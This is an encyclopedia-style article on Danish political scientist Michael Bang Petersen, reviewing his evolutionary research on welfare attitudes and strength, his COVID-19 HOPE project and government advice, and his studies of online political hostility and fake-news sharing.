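# Michael Bang Petersen: career, research on online politics and public advisory work

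## Career and the evolutionary approach to political behaviour

Michael Bang Petersen (born 1980) is a Danish political scientist and a professor at Aarhus University. He specialises in evolutionary political psychology, which studies political attitudes as products of mental mechanisms that evolved for life in small groups. He became widely known in Denmark for leading the research project HOPE ("How Democracies Cope with COVID-19") from 2020 and advising the Danish government while the project ran. He has also studied online political hostility (threats, insults and harassment in political discussions), and he now leads the Danish power inquiry, a national research project on power and democracy.

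### Posts, honours and funding

Petersen has spent his whole career at Aarhus. He earned his PhD in political science there in 2007 and became an assistant professor the same year, an associate professor in 2010 and a full professor in 2014, at 34.

According to his Academia Europaea membership page, Michael Bang Petersen received the Erik Erikson Early Career Award from the International Society of Political Psychology in 2017. He probably became a member of the Royal Danish Academy of Sciences and Letters in 2019, the year given in the page's list of honours, although the accompanying biography mentions the appointment in the same sentence as the 2017 award. In 2022 Academia Europaea elected him a member, Queen Margrethe II made him a Knight of the Order of Dannebrog for his contributions to Danish science and his role in the pandemic, and the Danish Ministry of Higher Education and Science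 gave him its Research Communication Award, worth 200,000 kroner.

According to that biography, by August 2022 he had published around 100 peer-reviewed articles and two books and raised more than 120 million kroner in external funding as a project leader or co-leader.

### From an ancestral problem to a modern opinion

Researchers in evolutionary political psychology start with a problem that people in small foraging groups would have faced repeatedly. They then work out what kind of mental mechanism would have solved it and which cues would have triggered that mechanism. Most human populations gave up foraging only a few thousand years ago. Petersen and his co-authors think this is too short a time for natural selection to have built complex new mechanisms, so people today should still have the old ones. If a modern policy debate presents the same cues, it should trigger the mechanism and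 push opinion toward the response that suited small groups, whether or not that response makes sense in a country of millions.

Petersen has developed the evolutionary approach most fully in the case of welfare. *Who Deserves Help?* (2012), written with Daniel Sznycer, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who all worked at the University of California, Santa Barbara, starts from hunting. Large game is nutritious but an unreliable source of food. Illness or bad luck can leave even a good hunter with nothing, while at other times he kills more than his family can eat or store. A hunter with a surplus loses little by sharing it, and a hungry neighbour gains a lot. The neighbour's debt also insures the hunter against later shortages, provided that fortunes reverse often enough and that people who receive also give when their turn comes.

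Food sharing is vulnerable to cheaters, people who take without contributing. Effort is a better cue for spotting them than the amount of food a person brings back, because someone who tries hard may still return with nothing through bad luck or lack of skill. So, the argument goes, humans evolved to watch for effort and respond to it with two emotions. Compassion moves people to help someone in need who is trying. Anger is a bargaining tool for getting more in future from someone who isn't trying, which is usually better than shunning him in a band with few possible partners.

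The same psychology should lead voters in a welfare state to judge claimants by whether they seem to want work. In *Social Welfare as Small-Scale Help*, Petersen (2012) called this rule of thumb the deservingness heuristic.

Researchers already knew that support for welfare depends on whether recipients seem lazy. They had attributed this to American individualism, means-tested benefits, or ideology. Petersen and colleagues challenge the first two explanations with survey data from 49 countries, many of which are not notably individualistic and do not rely on means tests. In all but one country, people who blamed poverty on laziness were significantly more opposed to government efforts to reduce poverty. These data are weaker evidence for an evolved mechanism, because free riders are a problem for any scheme of mutual help, and people could learn that from experience.

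### Who deserves help

In the central experiment, the researchers asked 207 Danish political science students to imagine a man on social welfare. One group learned nothing more about him. Another read that he had always held a regular job, had been injured at work and was very motivated to return. The rest read that he was fit and healthy, had never had a regular job and did not want one. All the students then said whether the job-training requirements for him should be stricter.

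On a scale from 0 to 1, support for stricter requirements averaged .57 for the man with no description. It was .20 higher for the lazy man and .22 lower for the unlucky one. Anger was also higher for the lazy man (by .26) and lower for the unlucky one (by .11), while compassion showed the reverse pattern. With both emotions held constant, the effect of the lazy description shrank from .20 to a statistically insignificant .09, and the effect of the unlucky one from .22 to .16. This fits the idea that anger and compassion produce much of the effect. But the experiment varied only the descriptions and measured the emotions, so it cannot rule out that students made up their minds first and then reported matching feelings.

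The results for ideology were more surprising. Among students who knew nothing about the man, support for stricter requirements was .58 lower at the most egalitarian end of the scale than at the least egalitarian end. Among students who had read that he was lazy or unlucky, the correlation with ideology was no longer significant (-.18 and .06, respectively). With only about seventy students per group, a modest effect may remain, especially given the estimate of -.18.

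A much larger study partly makes up for this. In *Just two statements can make Americans and Scandinavians agree about social welfare*, Aarøe and Petersen (2014) gave nearly the same three descriptions to nationally representative samples of about 1,000 Americans and 1,000 Danes. (Lene Aarøe is a colleague at Aarhus.) When given no details about the man, Americans were more sceptical than Danes. They were also more likely to associate welfare with laziness. When two sentences described his situation and motivation, the difference between the countries was no longer statistically detectable. This is probably the most solid finding in this line of work, and it doesn't depend on any particular claim about hunter-gatherers.

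The evolutionary part of the claim relies more on a narrower test. The psychologist Bernard Weiner had argued that people pity those who could not help their predicament and resent those who could. By that reasoning, low ability should earn compassion because nobody chooses it. Petersen and colleagues predicted instead that ability would hardly matter to either emotion once effort was taken into account, since a partner who tries is not a cheater, even if incompetent. They used a 2008 web survey of 1,537 Danes and a 2009 survey of 274 American students. Both included questions about whether most people on welfare make an effort and whether they are intelligent.

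The more effort respondents saw, the less anger they reported (correlations of -.47 in Denmark and -.44 in the United States) and the more compassion (.36 and .43). Perceived intelligence had weaker links with both emotions, and these nearly vanished after the researchers controlled for effort. Effort was also more closely linked to anger than to disgust or contempt. With the other emotions and perceived intelligence held constant, its correlation with anger was -.20 among Danes and -.27 among Americans, while its correlations with disgust and contempt were never stronger than -.10. The theory had ruled out a result that a credible rival theory allowed.

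Some of the other results are weaker. Danes with strong feelings about welfare recipients answered the welfare questions faster, which the researchers took as a sign of an evolved system at work. But the statistical model behind that result explains about 2 per cent of the variation in response times, and people with strong feelings about almost any subject might answer quickly. In the same survey, ideology was still the best predictor of opinion about welfare in general, and adding it to the model cut the coefficient for anger, disgust and contempt combined from -.19 to -.07.

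### Strength and redistribution

Biologists have a well-tested model of how animals fight over resources, called the asymmetric war of attrition, in which the stronger animal presses its claim and the weaker one gives way because it would lose anyway. In *The Ancestral Logic of Politics*, Petersen, Sznycer and colleagues (2013) reasoned that men should have inherited a version of this behaviour, with upper-body strength as the main component of fighting ability, and should treat economic redistribution as a conflict over resources. Strong men should therefore push harder for whatever benefits them. Among poor men, the strong should want more redistribution than the weak, and among rich men they should want less. Strength should make little or no difference among women, who had less to gain from physical fights.

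A person's physical strength does not affect tax policy, so rational-choice theory, the usual account of self-interest in political science, gives no reason to expect a link between strength and political views. This made the link an attractive test of the evolutionary approach.

The researchers measured the flexed bicep of each person's dominant arm and used questionnaires to record socioeconomic status and views on redistribution. They then tested whether the effect of strength on those views changed as status rose.

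| Sample | Men | Women | Mean age | Interaction among men | p (one-tailed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 113 | 110 | 21 | F = 7.83 | .003 |
| United States | 211 | 275 | 19 | F = 6.22 | .007 |
| Denmark (nationally representative) | 421 | 372 | 48 | F = 9.70 | .001 |

The predicted pattern appeared among men in all three countries and remained after controlling for age, body mass index, ideology and exercise, but it was small. Based on the F values, the interaction between strength and status appears to account for about 7 per cent of the variation that their separate effects leave unexplained in Argentina, 3 per cent in the United States and 2 per cent in Denmark. The Danish sample is the largest and the only representative one.

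The interaction was not significant among women in any country, but direct comparisons of men and women gave mixed results. The difference between the sexes was clear in the American data and not significant in Argentina. In Denmark it was significant (p = .033) only on a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. That choice is defensible because the researchers had predicted a direction, but a two-tailed test would have put the Danish result just above the usual 5 per cent threshold.

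### Stories fitted afterwards?

The statistician Andrew Gelman (2013), in *Response by Jessica Tracy and Alec Beall to my criticism*, included the link between strength and politics among findings he considered flawed by multiple comparisons, where some results will be significant by chance if researchers make enough comparisons. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, explain that this problem can arise without cheating, even when a researcher fixes the hypothesis in advance and runs a single analysis, if different data would have led to a different analysis. A study of strength and redistribution involves many such choices, for instance how to measure status or which controls to include.

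Gelman also thought that tying political attitudes to "fat arms" trivialised them. *Monkey butts, menstrual cycles, sex, and the color pink* (2015) replied that picking out a few supposedly flawed papers on one side of a debate does not show which side is right. That is a fair point, and a pattern found in three samples is less likely to be luck than a pattern found in one, although the same team analysed all three.

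In an independent test, *Is sociopolitical egalitarianism related to bodily and facial formidability in men?* (Price, Sheehy-Skeffington and colleagues, 2017) compared two models using measurements of 171 men, nearly all of them students at a British university. In the simple model, stronger men are less egalitarian regardless of wealth, while in the complex model, taken from the 2013 paper, the effect depends on wealth. The results partly supported both. Men with more formidable bodies were less egalitarian, but facial formidability made no difference. Wealth altered the relation between formidability and support for redistribution, but not quite as it had in the 2013 paper.

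The blogger Jacob Falkovich then reanalysed the British team's public data. Falkovich (2017), in *Strong men are socialist*, pointed out that the main result concerned social dominance orientation, a measure of how far a person approves of some groups dominating others, and had a p-value of .04. Formidability had no significant effect on support for redistribution (p = .4). Correcting for those two tests alone would raise the .04 to .08. He then ran a regression with grip strength as the predictor and bicep size held constant, and reached the opposite conclusion, that men with a stronger grip favoured redistribution more (p = .0086). He also offered a parody of an evolutionary explanation, in which muscular men depended on the charity of skinny endurance hunters. Although he did not believe it, the parody is still an effective criticism because the opposite finding was so easy to explain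 in evolutionary terms.

Petersen responded with more data in *Upper‐Body Strength and Political Egalitarianism* (Petersen and Laustsen, 2019), which brought together 12 samples with relevant measures. He and Laustsen knew of the statistical criticism, since they cite American Scientist's *The Statistical Crisis in Science* (2014), an article on the same forking-paths problem. *Muscular men prefer an unequal society* (Ulvgraven, 2018), an Aarhus University news article on the study, gives a total of 6,349 participants, of whom 1,875 were Danes and the rest Americans, Poles, Ukrainians, Venezuelans and Belarusians living in Lithuania. Some rated their own strength, while others squeezed or pressed measuring devices in a laboratory. The laboratory measures gave stronger correlations, as expected if strength itself matters and self-ratings are noisy. Overall, stronger men were more favourable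 to inequality, but there was no such link among women.

Petersen and his co-author Lasse Laustsen acknowledge that the correlation did not appear for some of the measures of support for inequality. More importantly for the theory, the 2013 finding that strength made poor men more favourable to redistribution did not hold up. In the pooled data, strength was associated with support for inequality among men in general. In Ulvgraven's article, Petersen puts more trust in the new result because the data set is much larger and the strength measures are more objective. Laustsen suggests that strong men with little money expect to climb the hierarchy by themselves and want it to be worth climbing.

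Strong poor men may oppose redistribution because they expect to rise, but the same theory has also been used to explain why they favour it (they would gain from it). Because the theory can fit either result, the 2013 test is much less interesting. Only the simple model remains, and although its correlation looks real, the explanation is still partly guesswork. The deservingness experiments provide stronger evidence. They assign the descriptions at random, the effects are about a fifth of the scale, and the main result was replicated in two large national samples.

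The strength research is also weak on cause and effect. In *Upper-Body Strength, Economic Redistribution and The Ancestral Logic of Politics*, an interview about the 2013 paper, the researchers said that they knew little about the causal mechanism and wondered whether building muscle in the gym could change a man's attitudes. Price and colleagues told some men that they were much more formidable than average and others that they were much less so, and saw no immediate change in their egalitarianism. In part of Petersen and Laustsen's study, a group of men trained their upper bodies for two months and became more positive towards inequality. How strongly this supports a causal effect depends on what happened to similar men who did not train. Petersen thinks that the influence runs mostly from strength to attitudes, but he concedes that right-wing men may simply be keener on the gym.

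## Pandemic surveys and advice to the Danish government

Petersen was advising the Danish authorities before he had a pandemic project. According to Aarhus University's *New research to explore consequences of coronavirus*, he used his research on people's deep-rooted fear of infection to suggest how officials could convey the seriousness of the outbreak. The prime minister, Mette Frederiksen, announced a partial lockdown on 11 March 2020. Eight days later, the Carlsberg Foundation (2020) announced a grant of 25 million kroner for his pandemic project, HOPE.

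### A daily survey of behaviour

HOPE's researchers wanted to know how democracies react to a severe crisis, and with what effects. According to the University of Copenhagen's *HOPE*, they studied how four things influenced one another: the epidemic, the decisions of governments and international organisations, the media, and citizens' behaviour and well-being. Petersen led the project together with Andreas Roepstorff, who directed the Interacting Minds Centre at Aarhus, the Copenhagen political scientist Rebecca Adler-Nissen, and Sune Lehmann, a professor at the Technical University of Denmark. (Adler-Nissen and Lehmann later sat on the government's expert group on big tech companies.)

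The team combined surveys with ethnographic studies, social media data, digital footprints and text scraped from the websites of news media and authorities. During the epidemic, they would analyse the data quickly and pass on the results. Afterwards, they would compare countries to see which strategies had prevented infection and which had led to deaths.

For the international surveys, the researchers kept interviewing new people online in Denmark, Sweden, Germany, France, Italy, Hungary, the United Kingdom and the United States. One paper, *Moralizing the COVID-19 pandemic*, uses about 94,000 responses from these surveys.

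The Danish survey became much more intensive when the country began to reopen in April 2020. According to Pandemic PACT's *HOPE*, an entry in a database of research grants, the researchers conducted 500 online interviews a day. They asked people whether they had been in a room with more than ten people the day before, how often they had washed their hands, and whether they had kept their distance. Each morning the answers went to the modelling group at Statens Serum Institut, Denmark's institute for infectious diseases. A change in behaviour takes about two weeks to show up in infection figures, so the survey could serve as an early warning.

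People may exaggerate how often they wash their hands. But to give an early warning, the modellers mainly needed to spot changes, and these would still be visible if people exaggerated by about the same amount every day.

The daily survey cost an extra 2.4 million kroner, which the foundation added to its original 25 million. The grant register entry, Carlsberg Foundation's *HOPE* (2020), lists a total of 30,280,534 kroner. That is about 2.9 million more than the two amounts combined, and neither source explains the difference.

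The Copenhagen team mainly studied social media. They had access to all the content on the Danish Health Authority's Facebook page and used it to study how citizens responded to information about face masks. They also used deleted Danish tweets to study which tweets disappear and why. They argued that researchers overestimate the amount of misinformation when they identify it by links to unreliable sources. The project, now closed, ran from 2020 to 2024, according to the University of Copenhagen.

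### Access to decision-makers

HOPE gave public opinion data and advice to the Danish parliament and government, and behavioural data to the health authorities. It also published its analyses on its website.

Petersen also held several advisory posts. Aarhus University's *Michael Bang Petersen appointed to assist the Epidemics Committee* lists him as a member of the government's external academic advisory group during the pandemic, and as an adviser to the Danish Health Authority, the World Health Organization's European office and the European Commission. From 2021 he also assisted the Epidemic Commission, an independent authority that advises ministers on dangerous diseases. (The university calls it the Epidemics Committee, but parliament has a separate committee with that name.) In 2022 the health ministry wanted more social science in the commission's work, and Universities Denmark chose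 him as one of three experts to provide it. He was not one of the commission's 11 members and attended only when invited.

Petersen (2021), in *At sikre opbakning og adfærd igennem en langstrakt krise*, a presentation to parliament's Epidemics Committee, reported that Danes had generally been ready to act when infections rose, and that a wave had taken them by surprise only in November 2020. In his view, "corona fatigue" was about how much the restrictions hurt, not how much people changed their behaviour. Opposition to restrictions grew when infections were low, and people mostly opposed those that affected them personally.

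Petersen recommended that politicians agree on the principles of a long-term strategy and involve citizens in it. He also warned about the shift from voluntary precautions to requirements such as the corona passport, which people had to show to enter certain places. Passports could reduce the cost of controlling the epidemic, but they raised concerns about freedom and personal data and might make people less willing to take precautions voluntarily.

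It is harder to say how much difference the advice made. When Denmark lifted its restrictions in February 2022, Petersen told the American television programme Amanpour and Company (*Denmark's "Live With It" COVID-19 Approach*, 2022) that politicians had made the decision on a recommendation from the health authorities. He thought this was right, since politicians answer to voters and must weigh health against the economy, well-being and democratic rights.

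### Does openness create trust?

Petersen's main argument about the pandemic is that people will trust authorities more if the authorities are open about drawbacks and uncertainty, and that people who trust the authorities will follow advice and accept vaccines. Openness should therefore lead more people to do both in the long run, even if bad news discourages some at first.

*Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines decreases acceptance* (Petersen, Bor and colleagues, 2021) tested the first step with more than 13,000 people, about half Danes and half Americans. Participants received either vague information about a vaccine or clear information about its positive or negative features. The researchers had registered their plans in advance, which leaves less room for the forking-paths problem that Gelman had raised about the research on strength.

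Clear information about negative features made people less willing to take the vaccine but increased their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance did not make people more willing, and it led to lower trust and more belief in conspiracy theories. (The university's press release, Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*, goes a little further and reports that vagueness lowered acceptance.)

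These were experiments, so the differences in people's answers can be attributed to the messages. This is good evidence for the first step, at least in the short term. It is also a problem for anyone who wants high vaccination rates soon, because honesty about side effects made people less willing to be vaccinated. Petersen argues that people who hesitate for a reason can still be persuaded, unlike those who suspect a cover-up, and that authorities will need trust when they offer another dose or face the next health crisis. That is plausible, but comparing the immediate effects of different messages cannot show that the later benefits outweigh the initial drop in willingness.

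Being open about real drawbacks is different from stressing doubt where there is little. The University of Copenhagen (2026) describes an experiment in which people read a text emphasising that a link could not be ruled out, on a question where scientists broadly agree. They rated vaccines as riskier and became less willing to get vaccinated. Petersen's argument doesn't require authorities to stress doubt in this way, but telling them to be open about uncertainty is poor advice unless the uncertainty they express is in proportion to the evidence.

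### Does trust create compliance?

The evidence for the second step is weaker. In *Betydningen af tillid under en krise*, a presentation at a parliamentary hearing on lessons from the pandemic, Petersen (2023) summed up his position as "trust saves lives". He cited research showing that people in high-trust countries changed their behaviour more during lockdowns and were more willing to take the vaccine. He also cited an estimate that 40 per cent fewer people worldwide would have caught the virus if every country had had Denmark's level of trust between citizens.

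That estimate comes from an exploratory comparison of 177 countries. High-trust countries tend to differ from others in many ways, including corruption and inequality, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of trust. The 40 per cent figure is therefore not an estimate of what a government could achieve by communicating better.

Jørgensen, Bor and Petersen surveyed 26,508 people in the eight HOPE countries between 19 March and 16 May 2020 for *Compliance without fear* (2021). People took more precautions if they saw the virus as a threat, or if they had a sense of self-efficacy, meaning that they felt informed and able to protect themselves. Fear made little difference among people with this sense of self-efficacy. Trust in institutions and in other people had "surprisingly little motivational power".

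The researchers interviewed part of the sample repeatedly and found that people's behaviour changed when their sense of self-efficacy did. This rules out explanations based on fixed differences between people, such as personality, but not all explanations based on things that change over time. Someone who starts keeping their distance may also feel more capable as a result. Still, the finding supports telling people clearly what to do, which doesn't depend on trust. In Aarhus University's *New COVID-19 Research* (2021), Petersen added that decision-makers often worry about panic, but that the data gave them no reason to.

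Other researchers have found a larger role for trust.

- *Protective behavior during the second wave of the COVID-19 pandemic in Denmark* (2022) reports that Danes with high institutional trust were more willing to follow health advice, and that fear was less closely linked to behaviour among them.
- The University of Copenhagen's *Trust hardly makes us careless and complacent in crisis situations* describes a study of the first Danish lockdown in which people who trusted the government and authorities complied more in practice, as well as by their own account.
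- The Loop's *Coronavirus restrictions*, a post on a political science blog, covers seven survey waves in Austria, Britain and Germany. Trust was strongly associated with compliance only among people who were not very afraid.

The last result may explain some of the disagreement. In March 2020 many people were frightened enough to take precautions whatever they thought of the government, so trust made little further difference. But the three-country study tested for a simple shift from fear mattering at first to trust mattering later, and did not find one. The Danish lockdown study doesn't fit this explanation well either, since it covers the same early period in which Petersen's team found little effect.

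Trust probably matters more for vaccination than for distancing, because most people have to take someone else's word that a vaccine is safe, while anyone can see the point of standing further apart. Petersen's argument about trust is most convincing for vaccination and much less convincing as a general explanation of why people complied.

### Condemning the unvaccinated

Petersen became most critical of official policy when it concerned unvaccinated people, the group among whom trust matters most if it matters for vaccination. The background to his criticism is a study in *Nature* led by Alexander Bor, then a postdoc at Aarhus. It used experiments embedded in online surveys in 21 countries, with 15,233 participants according to Scimex's *The Great Divide*.

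Many vaccinated people disliked the unvaccinated, thought them incompetent and untrustworthy, and did not want a close relative to marry one. According to Aarhus University's *The unvaccinated face discriminatory attitudes world-wide*, this prejudice was at least as strong as prejudice against immigrants, drug addicts and ex-convicts. Unvaccinated people showed almost no prejudice towards the vaccinated. In a separate survey in the United States, vaccinated people also supported restricting the rights of the unvaccinated, such as the rights to move into the neighbourhood and to express political views freely on social media.

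Petersen and his colleagues think vaccinated people see the unvaccinated as free riders, much as voters see welfare claimants who do not want to work. The experiments can show that people judge someone differently when they learn that the person is unvaccinated, but they provide less evidence about why. The difference between vaccinated and unvaccinated participants is a correlation, because the researchers did not assign participants to either group.

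The Danish government gave the team a chance to study condemnation in practice. It had dropped the corona passport along with other restrictions in September 2021, but on 8 November Frederiksen announced its return. She said that life would become more burdensome for the unvaccinated and that she thought it should. The Spectator (2021) quotes her as adding, "there are no excuses to not go out and get vaccinated".

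*Increased pressure lowered trust among unvaccinated during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jørgensen, Bor and Petersen, 2024) used 24,934 responses from HOPE's daily surveys to compare how trust in the handling of the pandemic changed among vaccinated and unvaccinated people. Trust fell by 11 percentage points among the unvaccinated and stayed high among the vaccinated. Unvaccinated people also became less motivated to contribute to the collective effort and less confident that they could cope with the virus.

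This design supports a causal conclusion if trust in the two groups would have moved in parallel without the press conference, which daily data make easier to check. A harder problem is that membership of the groups changed. Vaccinations rose after the announcement, and if the more trusting unvaccinated people got vaccinated, average trust among the rest would fall even if nobody had changed their mind. This could explain some of the drop, though probably not all of it. The study also cannot separate the effect of the passport from the effect of Frederiksen's tone.

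The policy seems to have achieved its immediate aim, but with drawbacks. Petersen did not reject mandates altogether. In the *Amanpour and Company* interview, he said that a government relying on voluntary vaccination must at some point accept that some people will not take the vaccine. If it cannot accept this, he said, it should impose mandates "with sorrow" rather than "moralistic triumph".

### Denmark's head start

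Denmark had high trust before the pandemic, so its experience may be weak evidence of what openness can achieve. Petersen told Amanpour and Company that low corruption, equality and a small, ethnically homogeneous population had put the country in a privileged position. He also insisted that conduct during the crisis mattered, and that authorities earn trust by showing that they trust the public with unpleasant truths.

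Petersen's own figures make the objection stronger than this answer suggests. In the 2021 presentation, he told parliament that public support had fallen over time in Denmark, as in other democracies, and that the main difference was Denmark's higher starting point. If so, good crisis communication can explain little of the difference. The vaccine experiments are a better reply, because half the participants were American and the experiments compared messages rather than countries.

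Folketinget's *Håndteringen af covid-19 i foråret 2020* (2021), written by an independent expert group, examines the period from January to April 2020. The group found that the Danish Health Authority had not supported the government's closure of schools and daycare at that point, although both agreed that society needed to slow down. The government did not make this disagreement clear to the public at the press conference on 11 March. Yet Petersen later reported that Danes had, on the whole, felt well informed during the pandemic. A trusting population can apparently overlook a serious lapse in openness, at least for a while, or may not notice it until much later.

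### Adviser and assessor

Petersen advised the government while leading HOPE, the project that measured how well the public received its policies. This gave him an obvious reason to view the Danish response favourably. He also had considerable influence over the evidence. Even parliament's review reproduces a HOPE graph of how many Danes said they had changed their behaviour to a high degree.

The review is not enough to judge whether his advice was good. It covers events only up to April 2020, before the vaccines and his work for the Epidemic Commission. It assesses medical advice, administration, law, the health service and relations between government and parliament, but has no heading for behavioural advice.

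His advisory role had some safeguards. A private foundation paid for HOPE, and Petersen declared this funding at a parliamentary hearing in 2023, along with his positions on the Danish Health Authority's vaccination council and as an expert for the Epidemic Commission. More importantly, he was willing to criticise the authorities. The results on the November press conference were public within a month, while he was still an adviser. At the hearing, he pointed to research suggesting that Norway's health authorities had communicated uncertainty better. He also brought up officials' refusal of a request for information about capacity early in the epidemic, which they had justified as a way to prevent "unrest and panic".

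He wanted future governments to weigh infection, the economy, well-being and civil liberties explicitly against one another, and to bring in independent experts from several disciplines. These criticisms of how Denmark handled the crisis make it hard to see him as a mouthpiece for the government, but they all fault officials for not doing what he recommends. They are much weaker evidence that he would have noticed, or published, findings that his own advice was wrong. *Compliance without fear* is the best sign that he would. In it, he and his colleagues reported that trust, which was central to his later message to parliament, had done little to change behaviour in the first wave.

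## Experiments and surveys on online hostility and false news

When the Carlsberg Foundation funded Petersen's project Research on Online Political Hostility (ROPH) in 2019, he thought that much online hostility came from fairly ordinary people. In Aarhus University's *Large research grant to combat political hostility and threats on social media*, he described "micro-radicalization", in which people with minor political frustrations become briefly aggressive when they argue online. One reason, he said, was that people find it harder online to read others' intentions and control their own emotions. By 2021, he and Alexander Bor had published a test of this kind of explanation and found little support for it.

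ROPH began in January 2020 with Petersen as director, and Aarhus University's *Meet the team* page, revised in March 2026, still lists him in that role. The Carlsberg Foundation's grant entry, *ROPH* (2019), gives the amount as 15,945,072 kroner, slightly more than the university's figure of 15.7 million. The researchers planned to link social media data to surveys and public registers to see how people's offline lives carried over into their behaviour online.

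### Are people more hostile online?

The mismatch hypothesis starts from the same premise as Petersen's work on welfare, that human psychology is adapted to life in small groups. Face to face, people see each other's expressions and have a reputation to protect. Online, they lose most of these cues, can remain anonymous and can easily move to another community. Bor and Petersen (2021), in *The Psychology of Online Political Hostility*, derived three predictions from the hypothesis. People should behave worse online than offline, aggressive people should be especially drawn to online discussions, and readers should take more offence at the same words when they read them online.

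The two researchers ran eight studies with 8,434 participants in the United States and Denmark, which they chose because the two differ so much in trust and polarisation. The first two studies were surveys of 1,515 Americans and 1,041 Danes. The averages below are on scales from 0 to 1.

| | US online | US offline | Denmark online | Denmark offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How hostile discussions seem | .57 | .38 | .65 | .34 |
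| Respondent's own hostility | .07 | .07 | .06 | .07 |
| How often respondent talks politics | .18 | .25 | .19 | .26 |

Respondents thought online discussions were much more hostile than offline ones, but reported being about equally hostile themselves in both settings. Those who were hostile online were largely the same people who were hostile offline, with correlations of .89 in the United States and .87 in Denmark. Both kinds of hostility were more common among people who would take great risks for wealth or status.

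As the bottom row of the table shows, respondents talked about politics less often online, so the same amount of hostility could mean that the typical online conversation was nastier. The answers ranged from "never" to "several times a day" and are not counts, so they can't be used to calculate a rate of hostility per conversation. But in a later American survey of 770 people, respondents talked about politics about equally often online and offline and were still no more hostile online. That survey also covered a broader range of behaviour, from making fun of opponents to threatening them, and found a correlation of .84 between online and offline hostility.

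The other two predictions also found little support. Status-seekers talked more about politics both online and offline, without a clear preference for the internet. In the first two surveys, peaceable people tended to stay out of online discussions, which would leave hostile people overrepresented, but this pattern did not appear in the later American survey. To test whether people take more offence online, Bor and Petersen asked 1,317 Americans to imagine someone making a hostile comment at a dinner party, at a town hall meeting, in a private chat group or on a public forum. Participants found the comments no more offensive online.

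In another experiment, participants had to reply to a post about immigration in the same tone as the post. Their replies were on average 11 percentage points less hostile than the original, and status-seekers were no more likely than others to write something more hostile than the original. Status-seekers can apparently control their tone when they have a reason to, which makes it less likely that online hostility is accidental.

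Bor and Petersen think online discussion seems more hostile than offline discussion mainly because hostile people are more visible online, which they call the connectivity hypothesis. A rant on Facebook can reach thousands of strangers, far more people than would hear it at a dinner party. If they are right, people should notice the difference mostly in attacks on strangers. Danes reported seeing many more attacks on strangers online than offline (a difference of .21), but only slightly more attacks on themselves (.04). The American differences were .06 and .02. The explanation therefore looks convincing for Denmark but weak for the United States, where the difference in attacks on strangers is small compared with the .19 difference in how hostile discussions seem.

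### Can people report their own hostility?

Most of these results depend on people admitting to bad behaviour. If they understate it equally online and offline, the comparison still works. A harder problem is that people tend to give similar answers to two nearly identical lists of questions. In two surveys, Bor and Petersen randomised the order of the lists and compared people's answers to whichever list they saw first. They still found no extra hostility online. But this comparison cannot show whether the very high correlations are inflated, because calculating a correlation requires both sets of answers from the same people.

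They also checked the answers against behaviour. People who reported more online hostility wrote more hostile replies in an experiment, by about 0.3 standard deviations. In separate Twitter data, the same scale correlated at .25 to .33 with three automated measures of hostile language. The scale therefore reflects real behaviour, though far from perfectly. They did not run a similar check on what people say face to face, although the claim that hostile people are the same everywhere depends most on that half of the comparison.

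In *Political engagement and online political hostility among American X/Twitter users*, Rasmussen, Osmundsen and Petersen (2026) measured hostility from people's posts rather than self-reports. They collected 9.25 million posts from Americans who had also answered surveys, and scored each post by how close its words were in meaning to "political" and "hate". The method matched experts' labels for 74 per cent of posts, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing. That is a high error rate for a single post, but averaging over many posts should remove some of the noise.

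More hostile users were more interested in politics (a standardised association of .31) and more politically active online (.24). Users 1.5 standard deviations above the average for hostility had posted around 900 times and had about 370 followers, compared with about 420 posts and 220 followers for the average user. These findings support the idea that hostile people are more visible, although they don't show how those people behave offline.

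The associations remained when the researchers controlled for each user's share of political posts, so they are less likely to arise only because the measure, built partly on the word "political", picks out people who post a lot about politics. The results also don't fit the stereotype of the troll as a dropout with no real interest in politics. Jesper Rasmussen, another member of the project, argues in his dissertation, *Addressing Online Political Hostility*, that such hostility consists of deliberate political acts and that researchers are wrong to see it as merely triggered by platforms or personalities.

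### Inequality and hostility in 30 countries

If hostile people are much the same online and offline, countries with more of them should have more hostile online debates. Bor, Antoine Marie, Lea Pradella and Petersen tested this in a survey of 15,202 people in 30 countries on six continents. The study appeared as a preprint in 2024 and later in *Nature Human Behaviour*. Participants reported how often in the past 30 days they had seen people like themselves ridiculed, cursed at, humiliated or harassed in political discussions, and how often they had done such things themselves (Dolan, 2026, *Social media users tend to face more political hostility*).

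People in less democratic and more economically unequal countries reported more online hostility. The Conversation's *Is social media fuelling political polarisation*, which describes the same survey, gives Turkey and Brazil as examples. In all 30 countries, people who were hostile online were also hostile offline. Young men were the most hostile group. Status-seekers were more common in less democratic countries. The researchers suggest that inequality makes people compete harder for status, and that some do so by intimidating others.

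The study surveyed many individuals, but its claims about democracy and inequality rest on a comparison of only 30 countries. Less democratic countries also tend to have younger populations, which by itself would raise the average level of hostility. Hostile debate could also weaken democratic institutions, rather than the other way around. The study provides better evidence that online and offline hostility are linked outside rich Western countries than it does about the effects of inequality.

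People in different countries may also answer such questions differently. The team ran follow-up experiments with 4,294 Americans to test for such bias. A dice game gave no sign that people were hiding their hostility, and seeing a series of aggressive posts did not make them report less victimhood. Reading that the internet is toxic did make them report slightly more victimhood. People in democracies were more likely to see social media as a source of turmoil, so this bias may have raised the figures for democracies and made the difference between countries look smaller than it is. But the experiments were all done in the United States, so they cannot rule out that people in Turkey or Brazil understand the questions differently.

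### Who shares false news?

Petersen and his colleagues also think that people usually spread false news for a purpose. *Partisan Polarization Is the Primary Psychological Motivation behind Political Fake News Sharing* (Osmundsen, Bor and colleagues, 2021) compared three explanations for why people share false political news: they might be ignorant or lazy, they might want to disrupt society, or they might want to attack the other party.

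The researchers surveyed more than 2,300 American Twitter users, matched the answers to the news stories these users had shared, and analysed the tone of over 500,000 headlines. People who said they hated their political opponents were the most likely to share false news. They also favoured stories useful for disparaging those opponents. The same motives predicted sharing of partisan stories from credible outlets, so sharing false news seems to be an extension of ordinary partisan behaviour.

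The study has an advantage over most research on the subject because it records what people shared rather than what they say they would share. But it is correlational, so hatred of the other party may not be what causes the sharing. Someone who spends hours a day with partisan media, for example, could come to hate the other party and also come across more false stories. In PsyPost's *New study suggests that people share fake news on Twitter* (2021), one of the researchers was reluctant to make strong causal claims and noted that the results might not apply to other platforms or to less polarised countries.

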